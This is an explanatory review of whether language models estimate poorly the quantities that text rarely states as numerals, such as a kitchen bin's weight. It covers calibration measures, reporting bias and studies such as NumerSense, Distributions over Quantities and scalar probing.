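# Do language models estimate quantities badly when text rarely states them as numbers?

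## What does it mean for a model's numerical estimates to be calibrated?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. People often ask these models for numbers, such as the population of a town or the time it takes to paint a room. Some of these numbers appear often in print, while others rarely do, even though most adults have a fair idea of them.

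Mount Everest's height, 8,849 metres, appears in encyclopedias, schoolbooks and news reports, but hardly anyone writes down the weight of a full kitchen bin, though most people have lifted one many times. The closest published figures measure other things. Sustainability Victoria's *Report Victorian Statewide Garbage Bin Audit 2014 Recyclables* gives an average of 9.7 kg for a household's weekly garbage bin in that Australian state, but a week's garbage is more than one kitchen bin holds. Merseyside Waste Disposal Authority's *Volume Kg Conversion factors* (2024) lists the capacity of a small or medium pedal bin as 30 litres and that of a large kitchen bin as 60. It also lists the weight per litre of various wastes, including 0.425 kg for food and 0.01 kg for plastic bottles. At those weights, a full 30-litre bin could weigh anything from 0.3 kg to nearly 13 kg depending on its contents,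 and the list has no figure for the mixture that people throw away.

Everest's height is a *written quantity*, meaning that its value appears as a numeral next to the thing it describes in many of a model's training documents. The weight of the bin is an *unwritten quantity*, one that writers imply or take for granted but rarely or never state as a numeral. The hypothesis is that language models estimate unwritten quantities worse than written ones.

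The case for the hypothesis rests on how models probably learn sizes. Stanford AI Lab's *How heavy is an elephant?* cites a web page that puts African elephants at 5,000 to more than 14,000 pounds, and suggests that a model learns the scale of elephants partly from numerals like these, printed near the noun. There are few such numerals for the kitchen bin, partly because writers tend to mention the unusual and leave out the ordinary, which researchers call reporting bias. But a model may also be able to learn about weight by combining clues that contain no numerals, such as a story in which a child drags the rubbish to the door or a complaint about a bag that split. So the hypothesis could easily be false.

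### Two versions of the hypothesis

The accuracy version of the hypothesis is that a model's single best guesses are further from the truth for quantities that text rarely states as numbers. The calibration version is that the ranges a model gives around those guesses do not widen enough to make up for the larger errors.

The accuracy version of the claim could be true of a model while the calibration version is false. Suppose the bin weighs 5 kg. A model answers 8,849 metres for Everest, with a range of 8,840 to 8,860, and 3 kg for the bin, with a range of 1 to 10. The guess about the bin is much worse, but its range is wide and contains the true weight. If this happened across hundreds of questions, the model would be less accurate about unwritten quantities, but users could tell from the wide ranges. A model that answered 3 kg with a range of 2.8 to 3.2 would be equally inaccurate and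 far more likely to mislead someone.

### How a model produces a number

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, called the pretraining data. Software splits this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; a long numeral may take up several. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining therefore compares the model's numbers only with text, not with the actual quantities in the world. Later stages of training turn the model into an assistant that answers questions.

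To answer a question, the model computes a long list of numbers at each layer. These lists are its *hidden states*. They may contain information about an object's weight that does not reach the written answer, so an estimate that researchers extract from them can differ from the *text output*, the estimate the model writes when asked.

That written estimate can take two forms. A *point estimate* is a single best guess, such as 3 kg. A *stated range* is a lower and an upper bound with a confidence level, such as "90% confident that it is between 1 and 10 kg".

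A model's stated confidence level is also just text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues from this that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. This is a good reason to doubt the ranges a model states, but it does not prove that they must be poorly calibrated. The paper accepts that calibration can come from outside, for example when engineers adjust a model's output using questions with known answers.

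Researchers also apply "calibration" to the probabilities that a model computes for the next token. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a sentence about someone reaching blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The model put 99.7% of its probability on "red" as the marble's colour, when about 50% would have been right. A model that fails this way may still write "about 50%" when asked for the chance of red. For stated ranges, calibration concerns the bounds that the model writes.

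### Error on a log scale

To compare guesses about Everest with guesses about a bin, a researcher needs a measure of error that works for both. Plain subtraction does not. An error of 50 metres on Everest is small, while an error of 50 kg on a kitchen bin is absurd. The usual solution is to look at the ratio of the estimate to the true value and take its logarithm:

$$\text{log error} = \left|\log_{10}\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{true value}}\right|$$

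If a bin weighs 5 kg, guesses of 50 kg and 0.5 kg are both off by a factor of ten, which is a log error of 1, or one *order of magnitude*. A guess of 10 kg has a log error of 0.3. A guess of 8,000 metres for the height of Everest has a log error of 0.04.

Some tests already use this scale. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, whose answers are given as powers of ten. For example, the answer to how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania is 13, meaning 10 to the power of 13.

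A weakness of the log scale is that it counts a 10% error the same for Everest and for the bin, although an estimate that far off would be bad for Everest and remarkably good for the bin. Whether a log error is large depends on how precisely anyone could know the answer.

### Coverage

A single range is either right or wrong, and neither outcome reveals much about calibration. Researchers therefore ask a model many questions and compute *coverage*, the share of its ranges that contain the true value:

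$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{ranges that contain the true value}}{\text{all ranges given}}$$

A model's ranges are *calibrated* when their coverage, the share that contain the truth, equals the stated confidence level. If a model gives ten ranges at 90% confidence and six contain the truth, coverage is 60%. The ranges are too narrow for 90% confidence, which is called overconfidence. If all ten had contained the truth, that would hint at underconfidence. Tests so far have usually found overconfidence. In those by Epstein and colleagues, 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time.

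Ten questions is a very small sample. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer hits about once in every 80 sets of ten, so a 60% hit rate is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. Eight hits would be almost no evidence, because the same model would get eight or fewer about a quarter of the time.

Coverage also ignores how far off a miss was. In an example from the tutorial *Evaluating a prediction interval*, five of six ranges contain the true value, so coverage is 83%. The sixth range starts at 37,520, just above the true value of 37,463, but coverage would be the same if it had missed by a million.

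Averaging is a bigger problem for the question of unwritten quantities. Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for 50 written quantities and 50 unwritten ones, and the ranges contain the true value for all 50 written quantities but only 40 of the unwritten ones. Its overall coverage is exactly 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its coverage is 100% for written quantities and 80% for unwritten ones, as the calibration version predicts. A study has to report the two groups separately to show this difference.

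The same problem can arise when a model states its confidence in an answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that is right 70% of the time could state 70% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Real models behave somewhat like this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their stated confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the task. On an estimation task with a generous margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time, while on some harder tasks, such as logical reasoning, they were overconfident. If ranges behave like this too, they will be too narrow on hard questions, whether or not text states the answer.

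### Why coverage is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give useless estimates. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasts, that a model which always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" gets full coverage. A model could even match a 90% target exactly by giving such ranges for nine questions out of ten and a deliberately wrong one for the tenth.

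People dislike such answers. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe an experiment in which respondents compared two estimates of the number of member countries of the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. The experimenters told them that the correct number was 159, yet 90% preferred the narrow estimate, which excluded it. If readers reward narrow ranges, writers will tend to supply them, and a model that learns from their text may well do the same. This is a conjecture, and it would apply whether or not text usually states the quantity as a number.

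A good measure therefore has to take account of both width and misses. The *Winkler interval score* does this. For a range from l to u and a true value y, it is

$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\; y - u,\; 0)$$

Here α is the share of misses the confidence level allows, so α is 0.1 for a 90% range. The first part is the width of the range. The second part is zero if the range contains the truth, and otherwise grows with the distance between the range and the truth. Lower scores are better. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, calls the faults that the score penalizes "cowardice" and "recklessness".

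For the bin that weighs 5 kg, a 90% range of 2 to 4 kg is 2 kg wide and misses the true weight by 1 kg. The miss is multiplied by 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% range, so the score is 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. A range of 2 to 10 kg contains the true weight, so its score is its width, 8. The table adds a range too wide to be useful and also gives each score on a log scale.

| 90% range for a 5 kg bin | Contains the truth? | Winkler score | Score on a log scale |
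|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 kg | No | 22 | 2.24 |
| 2 to 10 kg | Yes | 8 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 to 1,000 kg | Yes | 999.99 | 5.00 |

The factor 2/α ensures that a model gets its best average score by reporting bounds that match its own probabilities. Statisticians call such a score *proper*. For a 90% range, the factor is 20. Suppose a model raises its upper bound by one gram. This adds one gram of width, but removes 20 grams' worth of penalty if the truth lies above the bound. Raising the bound therefore lowers the average penalty, width included, as long as the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above it. So the best upper bound leaves a 5% chance above it, the best lower bound leaves 5% below it, and the range between them holds the remaining 90%.

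The table includes a log column because the plain score is in kilograms for bins and metres for mountains, so an average of the two would mostly reflect the mountains. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to the logarithms of the bounds and the true value instead, which keeps the score proper. The log column does the same in base ten.

Even on a log scale, a worse average score for unwritten quantities would not show that the model is worse calibrated on them, because the score also worsens when the model knows less. A range of 8,840 to 8,860 metres for Everest scores 0.001, and a range of 2 to 10 kg for the bin scores 0.70, but both may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty. The score therefore has to be reported with each group's coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value.

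### Rival explanations

If a study finds that models do worse on quantities that text rarely states as numbers, the missing numbers may not be the cause, because these quantities tend to be hard to estimate for other reasons too. No known study compares rarely stated and often stated quantities while holding all of these other difficulties fixed, so each piece of evidence rules out only some of them as explanations.

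Quantities that text rarely states as numbers may be extreme in size, such as the number of ants on Earth or pennies in Pennsylvania, which puzzle-setters like to ask about. In the forecasts that Qin and Andriushchenko collected, coverage fell as the true values grew. All of their questions were about outcomes later than the models' training data, so a difference between written and unwritten answers is unlikely to explain the drop. A fair comparison of written and unwritten quantities would match them for size.

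Many unwritten quantities are also vaguely defined. The kitchen bin may hold 30 litres or 60, and mostly food or mostly packaging. The question could also be about the average bin or about any one bin, and a range that is right for single bins will look far too wide to a researcher who has the average in mind. Written quantities can be ambiguous too. When a user asked GPT-5.1 for Montréal's population in 2027, the model gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and a separate estimate for the city. But a published figure usually comes with a definition, while a researcher who asks about an unwritten quantity has to supply one.

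The effect of rarity is harder to isolate. A model may do badly on a quantity because its training data barely mention the thing, with or without numerals. Text often mentions kitchen bins but rarely gives their weights, whereas the few pages that mention an obscure mountain are likely to give its height. Researchers would need to count how often text names a thing and, separately, how often it gives the number.

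Finally, the questions may be hard for everyone. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and only 43% of the ranges contained the truth. People were overconfident even though the answers were available in reference books. And if people who take out the rubbish every week misjudge its weight by a factor of three, the same error from a model isn't evidence of a weakness specific to learning from text. The best test would use quantities that people judge well from experience but that text almost never gives as numerals. If a model estimated those badly but did well on written quantities of the same size, clarity and familiarity, the missing numerals would be the likely cause.

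## Which quantities does text state as numbers?

To test whether models do worse on quantities that text rarely states as numbers, a researcher first has to identify those quantities. Searching for numerals is a start, but writers also convey size without them, so text may give a model some information about a quantity even if nobody has printed the number.

### How a model picks up a quantity

A model's most direct evidence about a quantity is a numeral beside a noun. If a training document contains the sentence "The wardrobe weighs 80 kg", training makes the model more likely to predict "80" after "The wardrobe weighs". If another document gives 120 kg, training makes that number more likely too. Over many such sentences, the model predicts best when the probability it gives each number matches how often writers use that number there. So it learns the weights that people write down, which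 may differ from what wardrobes usually weigh.

A comparison shows which of two quantities is larger, but not how large either one is. If people write that a fox is lighter than a person but heavier than a goose, and other documents give the weights of people and geese, the fox's weight must lie between the two. The upper limit is still more than ten times the lower one, but further comparisons can narrow the range.

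Units also convey a rough amount without any numeral, as in "a few grams of saffron" or "tonnes of gravel". Number words are more precise, and they are very common. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed the British National Corpus, about 100 million words of British English from the late twentieth century. In its written texts, 66% of the numbers from 1 to 9 were written as words. A model can learn from "three" as well as from "3", but a researcher who searched only for digits would miss most small numbers.

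Writers also imply quantities that they take for granted. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives the examples "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days", which implies that they normally sleep at least once a day. Gordon and Schubert had already used simple patterns in text to learn roughly how often people do ordinary things, such as eating a sandwich or getting married.

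Finally, a model can infer a quantity from its consequences. If a cello fits in a car boot only with the back seats folded down, the boot is shorter than a cello when the seats are up. One such story gives only a limit on the boot's size, but thousands, about prams, suitcases and flat-pack shelves, could narrow it down considerably.

There is some evidence that language models learn limits more easily than typical values. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models released between 2018 and 2023. The models almost always gave a higher probability to sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" than to impossible reversals like "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently preferred sentences like "The nanny tutored the boy" to unlikely reversals like "The boy tutored the nanny". If the same is true of sizes, a model may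 learn what can't fit in a boot more easily than what a boot typically holds, but that is a guess from tests of events on models that are now old.

### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme used the term *reporting bias* for the gap between how often things occur and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text that Google had collected around 2006. Phrases such as "my head" and "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "gallbladder" appeared 17,419 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" was almost four times as common as "breathed", and "were late" appeared 15 times as often as "were on time".

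Their most useful example compares text with official statistics. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 120,000 miles, cars once every 390,000 miles and aeroplanes once every 80 million miles. The web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Dividing mentions by the number of crashes gives about 0.4 mentions for each car crash and 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are crude because the web pages also discuss other years and countries, but that can't explain such a large difference.

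Gordon and Van Durme offer two main reasons why text leaves out ordinary facts. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they don't state what everyone knows. The second is that people prefer to write about what interests them. So a writer will mention that a pencil is blue, but not that it is yellow, the usual colour in America.

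A quantity doesn't need to be unusual for text to state it, though, and being unusual isn't always enough. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed, even when it is unsurprising, but not the number of chipmunks killed, because readers care more about homes. A scratch on someone's arm may be rare and still too trivial to mention.

These counts and examples are mostly about events and properties, not numerals, but the same motives presumably affect which quantities people print. Writers give a figure when money, safety, law or a record depends on it. Airlines, for example, publish the weight of a suitcase because they charge for it. The figures closest to the weight of a full kitchen bin came from waste authorities, which have to plan for tonnes of rubbish.

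In Woodin and colleagues' data, informative writing, such as non-fiction books, contains about 11 numbers of ten or more per 1,000 words, while fiction and other imaginative writing contains about 1.4. So the texts that describe kitchens, queues and car journeys in the most detail may well contain the fewest numbers.

### Dogs in print

Reporting bias can distort an average. Suppose 90% of dogs weigh 20 kg and 10% weigh 60 kg, so the true mean is 24 kg. Writers seldom give the weight of an ordinary dog but often give the weight of a huge one, so the mean of the weights stated in text is above 24 kg.

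| Weight | Dogs per 1,000 | Share whose weight someone prints | Printed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| 60 kg | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The mean of the 29 printed weights is (9 × 20 + 20 × 60) / 29, or about 48 kg. That is twice the true mean, a log error of 0.3. The error in the median is even larger, because the median dog weighs 20 kg and the median printed weight is 60 kg.

In general, if a group makes up a share p of the population, has the value x, and gets into print at a rate r, then

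$$\text{mean of printed values} = \frac{\sum p\,r\,x}{\sum p\,r}$$

If the rate r is the same for every group, it cancels out and the mean is correct, even when r is tiny. The bias comes entirely from the difference between the rates, so more text does not reduce it. A collection a thousand times larger would contain 29,000 printed weights, and their mean would still be 48 kg.

A model need not inherit the reporting bias in its training text. It processes the words around each number, so it could learn that "the giant dog weighed" and "the average dog weighs" lead to different figures. Breed guides also print ordinary weights, because their readers want them. Experiments are needed to show whether models inherit the bias in practice.

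### Missing numbers and unrepresentative numbers

Text doesn't give the number for the kitchen bin, so a model has to work from indirect clues and, if well calibrated, will give a wide range. Text often states the weights of dogs, but the stated weights are unrepresentative, so a model could still be wrong by a factor of two.

Unrepresentative numbers may be the more dangerous of the two, because a model can't tell from them how little it knows. A model that has learned from 29,000 printed weights might reasonably estimate that the average dog weighs between 47 and 49 kg, and be badly wrong. But the harm depends on the question. If asked for the weight of a single dog chosen at random, the same model could answer "20 to 60 kg", which covers every dog in the example.

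Gordon and Van Durme recount a case of this kind from Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person in the database from that time was famous.

Unrepresentative numbers in text make models worse at estimating the quantities that text often states, which could hide a real disadvantage for quantities it rarely states. A researcher comparing the two groups should therefore check the printed values against measurements as well as count them.

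### Distributions over Quantities

A dataset called Distributions over Quantities comes close to a list of what people put in print. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, built it from billions of English web pages, using deliberately simple methods:

1. A program found each numeral with a unit, looked up what the unit measures, and converted the value to a standard unit. An acre-foot, for example, is a volume of about 1,233 cubic metres.
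2. It discarded sentences that contained a negation such as "not" or "without". Otherwise "the car is not 50 cm long" would have counted as evidence that cars are 50 cm long.
3. It collected the nouns, adjectives and verbs near the measurement. In the loosest version "near" meant anywhere in the same sentence, and in the strictest it meant within three words.
4. It pooled all the values for each word, so that "lion" ended up with a whole distribution of masses.

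The dataset covers ten dimensions: time of day, duration, length, area, volume, mass, speed, temperature, voltage and price. It contains about 118 million combinations of a noun and a dimension, but 86% of them appeared five times or fewer, and only about 0.2% appeared more than 1,000 times. Many of the rare combinations are accidental, such as a noun that happened to appear near a measurement of something else. Still, written measurements seem to cluster heavily around a small set of things.

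To check the results, Elazar and colleagues took the median value for 1,271 combinations and widened each median to a range between powers of ten. The median speed of a car was 99.7 km/h, which became 10 to 100 km/h. Three people then judged whether each range fitted its object. A majority accepted 69% of the ranges overall: 79% for length, 77% for speed, 61% for mass and 58% for price.

These raters lived in India, and some of the disagreement about prices was cultural. They said a suit could not cost 1,000 to 10,000 dollars, while American raters all thought it possible. With American raters, agreement on prices rose to 76%.

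A tenfold range is generous, so a failure rate of 39% for mass is high, but the method may have caused part of it. If the median car had been slightly faster, at 101 km/h, its range would presumably have become 100 to 1,000 km/h, and the raters would have been right to reject it.

The medians were more accurate for ranking objects that differ a lot. They gave the correct size order for about 88% of an existing set of 486 pairs of physical objects. On a new set that paired objects from the same category, such as a skunk and a lemur, they were right only 62% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 50% of the time.

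The errors show both problems. One bad extraction recorded nine miles as a length for Everest, from a sentence about seeing the mountain "from nine miles away". Such errors matter less as correct figures accumulate. The error for alfalfa is harder to fix because people write about it by the harvest, so its typical mass came out in tons, while the raters had a single plant in mind. Temperatures were too high almost everywhere. Turkey came out as the hottest country, with an average of 58.8°C, possibly in part because some figures came from recipes for cooking turkey.

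Elazar and colleagues nevertheless describe the dataset as "quite resilient" to reporting bias, because it draws on so many pages and does not depend on anyone writing an explicit comparison. The amount of data does protect it against stray errors, but as the dog example shows, not against some values being far more likely to be written down than others.

A quantity's absence from the dataset is only weak evidence that it is unwritten, because the dataset misses some of what text contains. It leaves out numbers without a unit, so "New York was a scorching 110" adds nothing to its record of New York. Its dimensions don't include plain counts, such as the number of people in a queue. It also can't use clues that contain no measurement, like the cello in the boot.

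Stanford AI Lab describes a later test that treated these distributions as the true weights, lengths and prices when measuring how much models know about scale. A model could do well on such a test by reproducing the figures people print, including weights in tons for alfalfa. The researchers recognised that the data were noisy, and also tested models against human comparisons and Amazon prices.

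### The numerals themselves

A model that knows little about an object has still seen many numerals, some far more often than others. Woodin and colleagues found 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. Of the whole numbers, 18% were 1 and 11% were 2. Round numbers appeared more often than their neighbours. For example, 100 appeared 14,819 times, while 99 appeared 881 times and 101 appeared 429 times.

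Counting numerals overstates how many quantities people write down, because numerals often don't state amounts. After allowing for size and roundness, the ten most over-represented numbers all lay between 1984 and 1993, and most numerals in that range were years. In *Numbers in context* (2024), Woodin and Winter give the sentence "Player number 23 took 2nd place by scoring 3 goals", in which only the 3 states an amount.

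Rounding itself does little harm to estimates. Winter, Woodin and Lorson note in *Rounding and magnitude* that a meeting attended by 197 or 204 people can acceptably be described as having "200 people", and they find that this tolerance grows with the size of the number. But an answer of 200 when the truth is 204 has a log error of less than 0.01, which is negligible compared with an error of a factor of two.

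Because some numbers appear in text more often than others, a model can look fairly good at estimating while ignoring what the sentence is about. In *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023) trained versions of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to fill in missing numbers in sentences such as "Tigers weigh ___ lbs". Their baseline always answered with the most common number in the training set. It had the right order of magnitude for 24% of the numbers in financial news and almost 50% in scientific articles, so any test of estimation needs a baseline like this one.

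They also tried a model that predicted only the order of magnitude and always gave the same value within it, such as 50 for anything between 10 and 100. In financial news, it found the right order of magnitude 74.4% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a model that also predicted the digits, but its average log error was larger. Thawani and colleagues attribute its success to how predictable the digits are. Most numbers in the news articles began with a small digit, with a peak near 2 because of years since 2000.

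A preference for small first digits is common in real data. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a close match in OLMo-mix-1124, an open 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They say they counted digit frequencies, however, whereas the law concerns only first digits. They also counted digits without the nouns beside them, so their result does not show which quantities text states as numbers.

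Shao and colleagues then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. The models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of the correct 10%, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit. Switching off a tiny share of the internal units that most favoured the digit 1 corrected some errors, but overall accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. This suggests that the preference for 1 contributes to mistakes, but Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the training text caused the preference.

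A preference for numbers that begin with 1 may even be useful for estimates. The numbers from 1 to 2 take up 30% of the distance from 1 to 10 on a log scale, so if a quantity could plausibly have almost any size, about 30% of its possible values begin with 1. A model that has learned this from text has learned a real pattern. The preference becomes a fault when the digits of the right answers are evenly spread, as Shao and colleagues had arranged.

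Models also do not simply repeat the numbers they have seen most. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probability that models gave to each whole number when asked for a random one, in ranges up to 100. Round numbers appear in text more often than others, but models fresh from pretraining gave multiples of ten only 0.92 to 1.12 times the probability that an even spread would give, excluding the ends of the range. After further training to follow instructions, models almost never chose multiples of ten, giving them 0 to 0.12 times the probability of an even spread.

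The result shows that the wording of a request and the later stages of training can affect a model's choice of number more than how often each numeral appears in the training data. Counting numerals in that data is therefore not enough to predict a model's guesses. However, choosing a random number differs from estimating a weight, where a round answer is often sensible.

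## Do language models miss everyday quantities that text leaves unsaid?

Since about 2019, researchers have tested models more directly by asking them about the counts, sizes, colours and durations of ordinary things. Early models did poorly on all four. Larger models later did much better on counts and colours, but the evidence of improvement on durations is weaker. The tests show that early models lacked a good deal of everyday knowledge, but most can't show whether the lack of numerals in text was the reason. They also measure only accuracy, since none requires a model to give a range with a confidence level.

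### Counting legs

In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested whether models know facts such as how many legs a bird has. Their dataset, NumerSense, consists of sentences with a number word removed, such as "A bird usually has ___ legs". The twelve candidate answers are "no" and the words from "zero" to "ten". A model ranks them by how likely each is to fill the gap, and its top choice counts as its answer.

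The sentences came from an existing collection of common-sense statements. Graduate students threw out the false and garbled ones, which left 1,131. About a third concern everyday objects such as bicycles, and the rest cover animals, geometry, units of measurement and a few other subjects.

BERT-Large, the bigger version of Google's BERT, answered that birds have four legs. It got 37.6% of the sentences right. The best model, RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT that learned from more text, got 45.9% right. After Lin and colleagues *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on 10,492 similar sentences, its score rose to 54.1%. People scored 89.7% from memory and 96.3% with access to Wikipedia.

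When Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with each of 1,000 random words, BERT-Large still gave "four" an average probability of 39%, about twice that of "two". The model had apparently learned which number usually goes with "legs" and made little use of the word for what the legs belonged to, which may explain its mistake about birds.

Even when a model answered correctly, a small change in wording could make it answer wrongly. BERT correctly answered that a car has four wheels, but changed its answer to two when the sentence mentioned "round wheels". Lin and colleagues added about 2,000 sentences altered in this way, which barely changed people's scores but lowered RoBERTa-Large's score over the whole set to 35.7%. That implies the model scored only about 30% on the altered sentences.

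Larger models soon closed much of the gap. Google's T5-11B scored 70.2% in January 2021, according to the leaderboard on USC INK Lab's *NumerSense* page. It has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than 30 times as many as RoBERTa-Large. Later that year, *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021) improved on that score by giving the model relevant statements that a language model had written first.

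| Who answered | Original sentences | Original and altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (2020) | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large (2020) | 45.9% | 35.7% |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned (2020) | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| T5-11B (2021) | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| T5-11B with generated statements (2021) | 79.2% | 72.5% |
| People, from memory | 89.7% | 88.3% |

The latest known scores come from *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2023), which tested three OpenAI models on 100 NumerSense questions. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, InstructGPT 63% and ChatGPT 79%. With so few questions, each score could easily be off by eight points or more. Bian and colleagues think the improvement over GPT-3 probably came from later training to follow instructions. If so, GPT-3 may have learned some of these facts from text without being able to use them in an answer. Models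 have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to current ones.

### Facts and measurements

The number of wheels on a bicycle is an unusual quantity because it has one exact value. *Predicting Numerals in Natural Language Text Using a Language Model* (Sakamoto and Aizawa, 2021) separates such facts from quantities that vary, such as the height of a man or the length of a film. A model can learn that spiders have eight legs as a fixed phrase, without understanding how much eight is. To estimate a man's height, it needs to learn that 171 cm is close to 170 cm and that 17 cm is absurd. NumerSense tests only fixed quantities, so it doesn't cover varying ones such as the weight of a kitchen bin.

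NumerSense also doesn't limit its test to quantities that text leaves unsaid. Text often states small counts in words, and some of the facts in the test, such as the seven days in a week or the six faces of a cube, must appear in print very often. Yet Lin and colleagues found that models did poorly in every category, including units and geometry. This suggests that the early models were weak overall and would have struggled however often text stated the answer.

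The scoring is also a poor fit for estimates. If the right answer is two, it counts "three" and "ten" as equally wrong, although their log errors are 0.18 and 0.70. Sakamoto and Aizawa showed that the choice of measure matters. They trained BERT to fill in missing numerals with a penalty that grew with the distance from the right number. Its answers were closer to the truth on average, but fewer were exactly right.

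### Weights, lengths and prices

Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings capture Scales?*, turned to quantities that vary. They didn't ask the models for numbers. Instead they looked for information about size in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. Their method, scalar probing, had three steps:

1. They put the name of an object into a fixed sentence, such as "The dog is heavy", and recorded the model's hidden state.
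2. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple statistical model, to predict the object's weight from the hidden state. The probe spread its prediction over 12 ranges, spaced evenly on a log scale so that each covers about one order of magnitude.
3. They tested the probe on objects that it had not seen, and repeated the process for lengths and prices.

The correct answers came from Distributions over Quantities, a collection of measurements that Elazar and colleagues gathered from web pages. A prediction counted as accurate if the range it rated most likely was also the most common range in the collection.

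For weight, a baseline that ignored the object was right 15% of the time. Probes on word2vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 26%. BERT scored 33%, and ELMo, which reads words letter by letter, scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with a ceiling of 54%, which is what a model would get by picking ranges at random in proportion to the printed weights. That ceiling is too low, because a model that knew the printed weights and always picked the most common range would score 100%. ELMo covered about half the distance from the baseline to the 54% ceiling.

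The study's most informative experiment changed the training text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models have trouble judging a number's size from ordinary numerals, since the first and last digits of 8,849 look equally important. So they trained a new version of BERT, called NumBERT, on text with every number rewritten in scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became the digits 3141, a special marker and the exponent 2, which gives the order of magnitude directly.

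NumBERT's most likely range was right slightly less often than BERT's, at 32% against 33% for weight and 40% against 42% for length. However, its predictions as a whole were closer to the printed distributions. For weight, NumBERT's *earth mover's distance* was 0.057 and BERT's was 0.062. This measure is zero for a perfect match and penalizes probability more the further it lies from where it should be.

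NumBERT also did better than BERT on two tests whose answers did not come from numerals on web pages. In comparisons such as whether a person is heavier than a fox, it matched human judgments 76% of the time, compared with 71% for BERT. It predicted the right price range for Amazon products 18% of the time, compared with 14% for BERT.

These differences are small, but they suggest how models learn scale. Zhang and colleagues changed only how numerals looked in the training text, yet this changed what a probe could read from "The dog is heavy", a sentence with no numeral. The most likely explanation, which they propose, is that during training, information about size passes from numerals to the nouns that appear with them.

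If models learn scale mainly that way, they should know little about the weight of a full kitchen bin. But the experiment doesn't show that they do, or that they can't also learn from comparisons and stories. Scalar probing could not have settled this, because every object in the test came from a list of things with published measurements. The models are also tiny by current standards, and researchers have since probed much larger ones.

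### The colour of bananas

Colour provides the cleanest tests of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out the ordinary. Most bananas that people see are yellow, but "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model that copies the text will therefore give a different answer from one that has learned what bananas usually look like.

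Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, built a dataset called CoDa to tell the two apart. Online workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. Of these, 198 have a single typical colour (such as carrots), 208 have a few (such as apples), and 115 can be almost any colour (such as shirts).

The digitised books showed the bias clearly. Names of objects that could be any colour followed a colour word about 20% of the time, compared with under 6% for objects with one typical colour.

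Paik and colleagues then had 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another relative of BERT) complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". On average, the models' colour rankings correlated more strongly with the biased counts from books (0.63) than with people's ratings (0.40 to 0.43).

Paik and colleagues also conclude that models did worst on objects with a single typical colour, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.40 for those objects and 0.43 for objects that can be any colour, and it varied between individual objects by far more than this difference.

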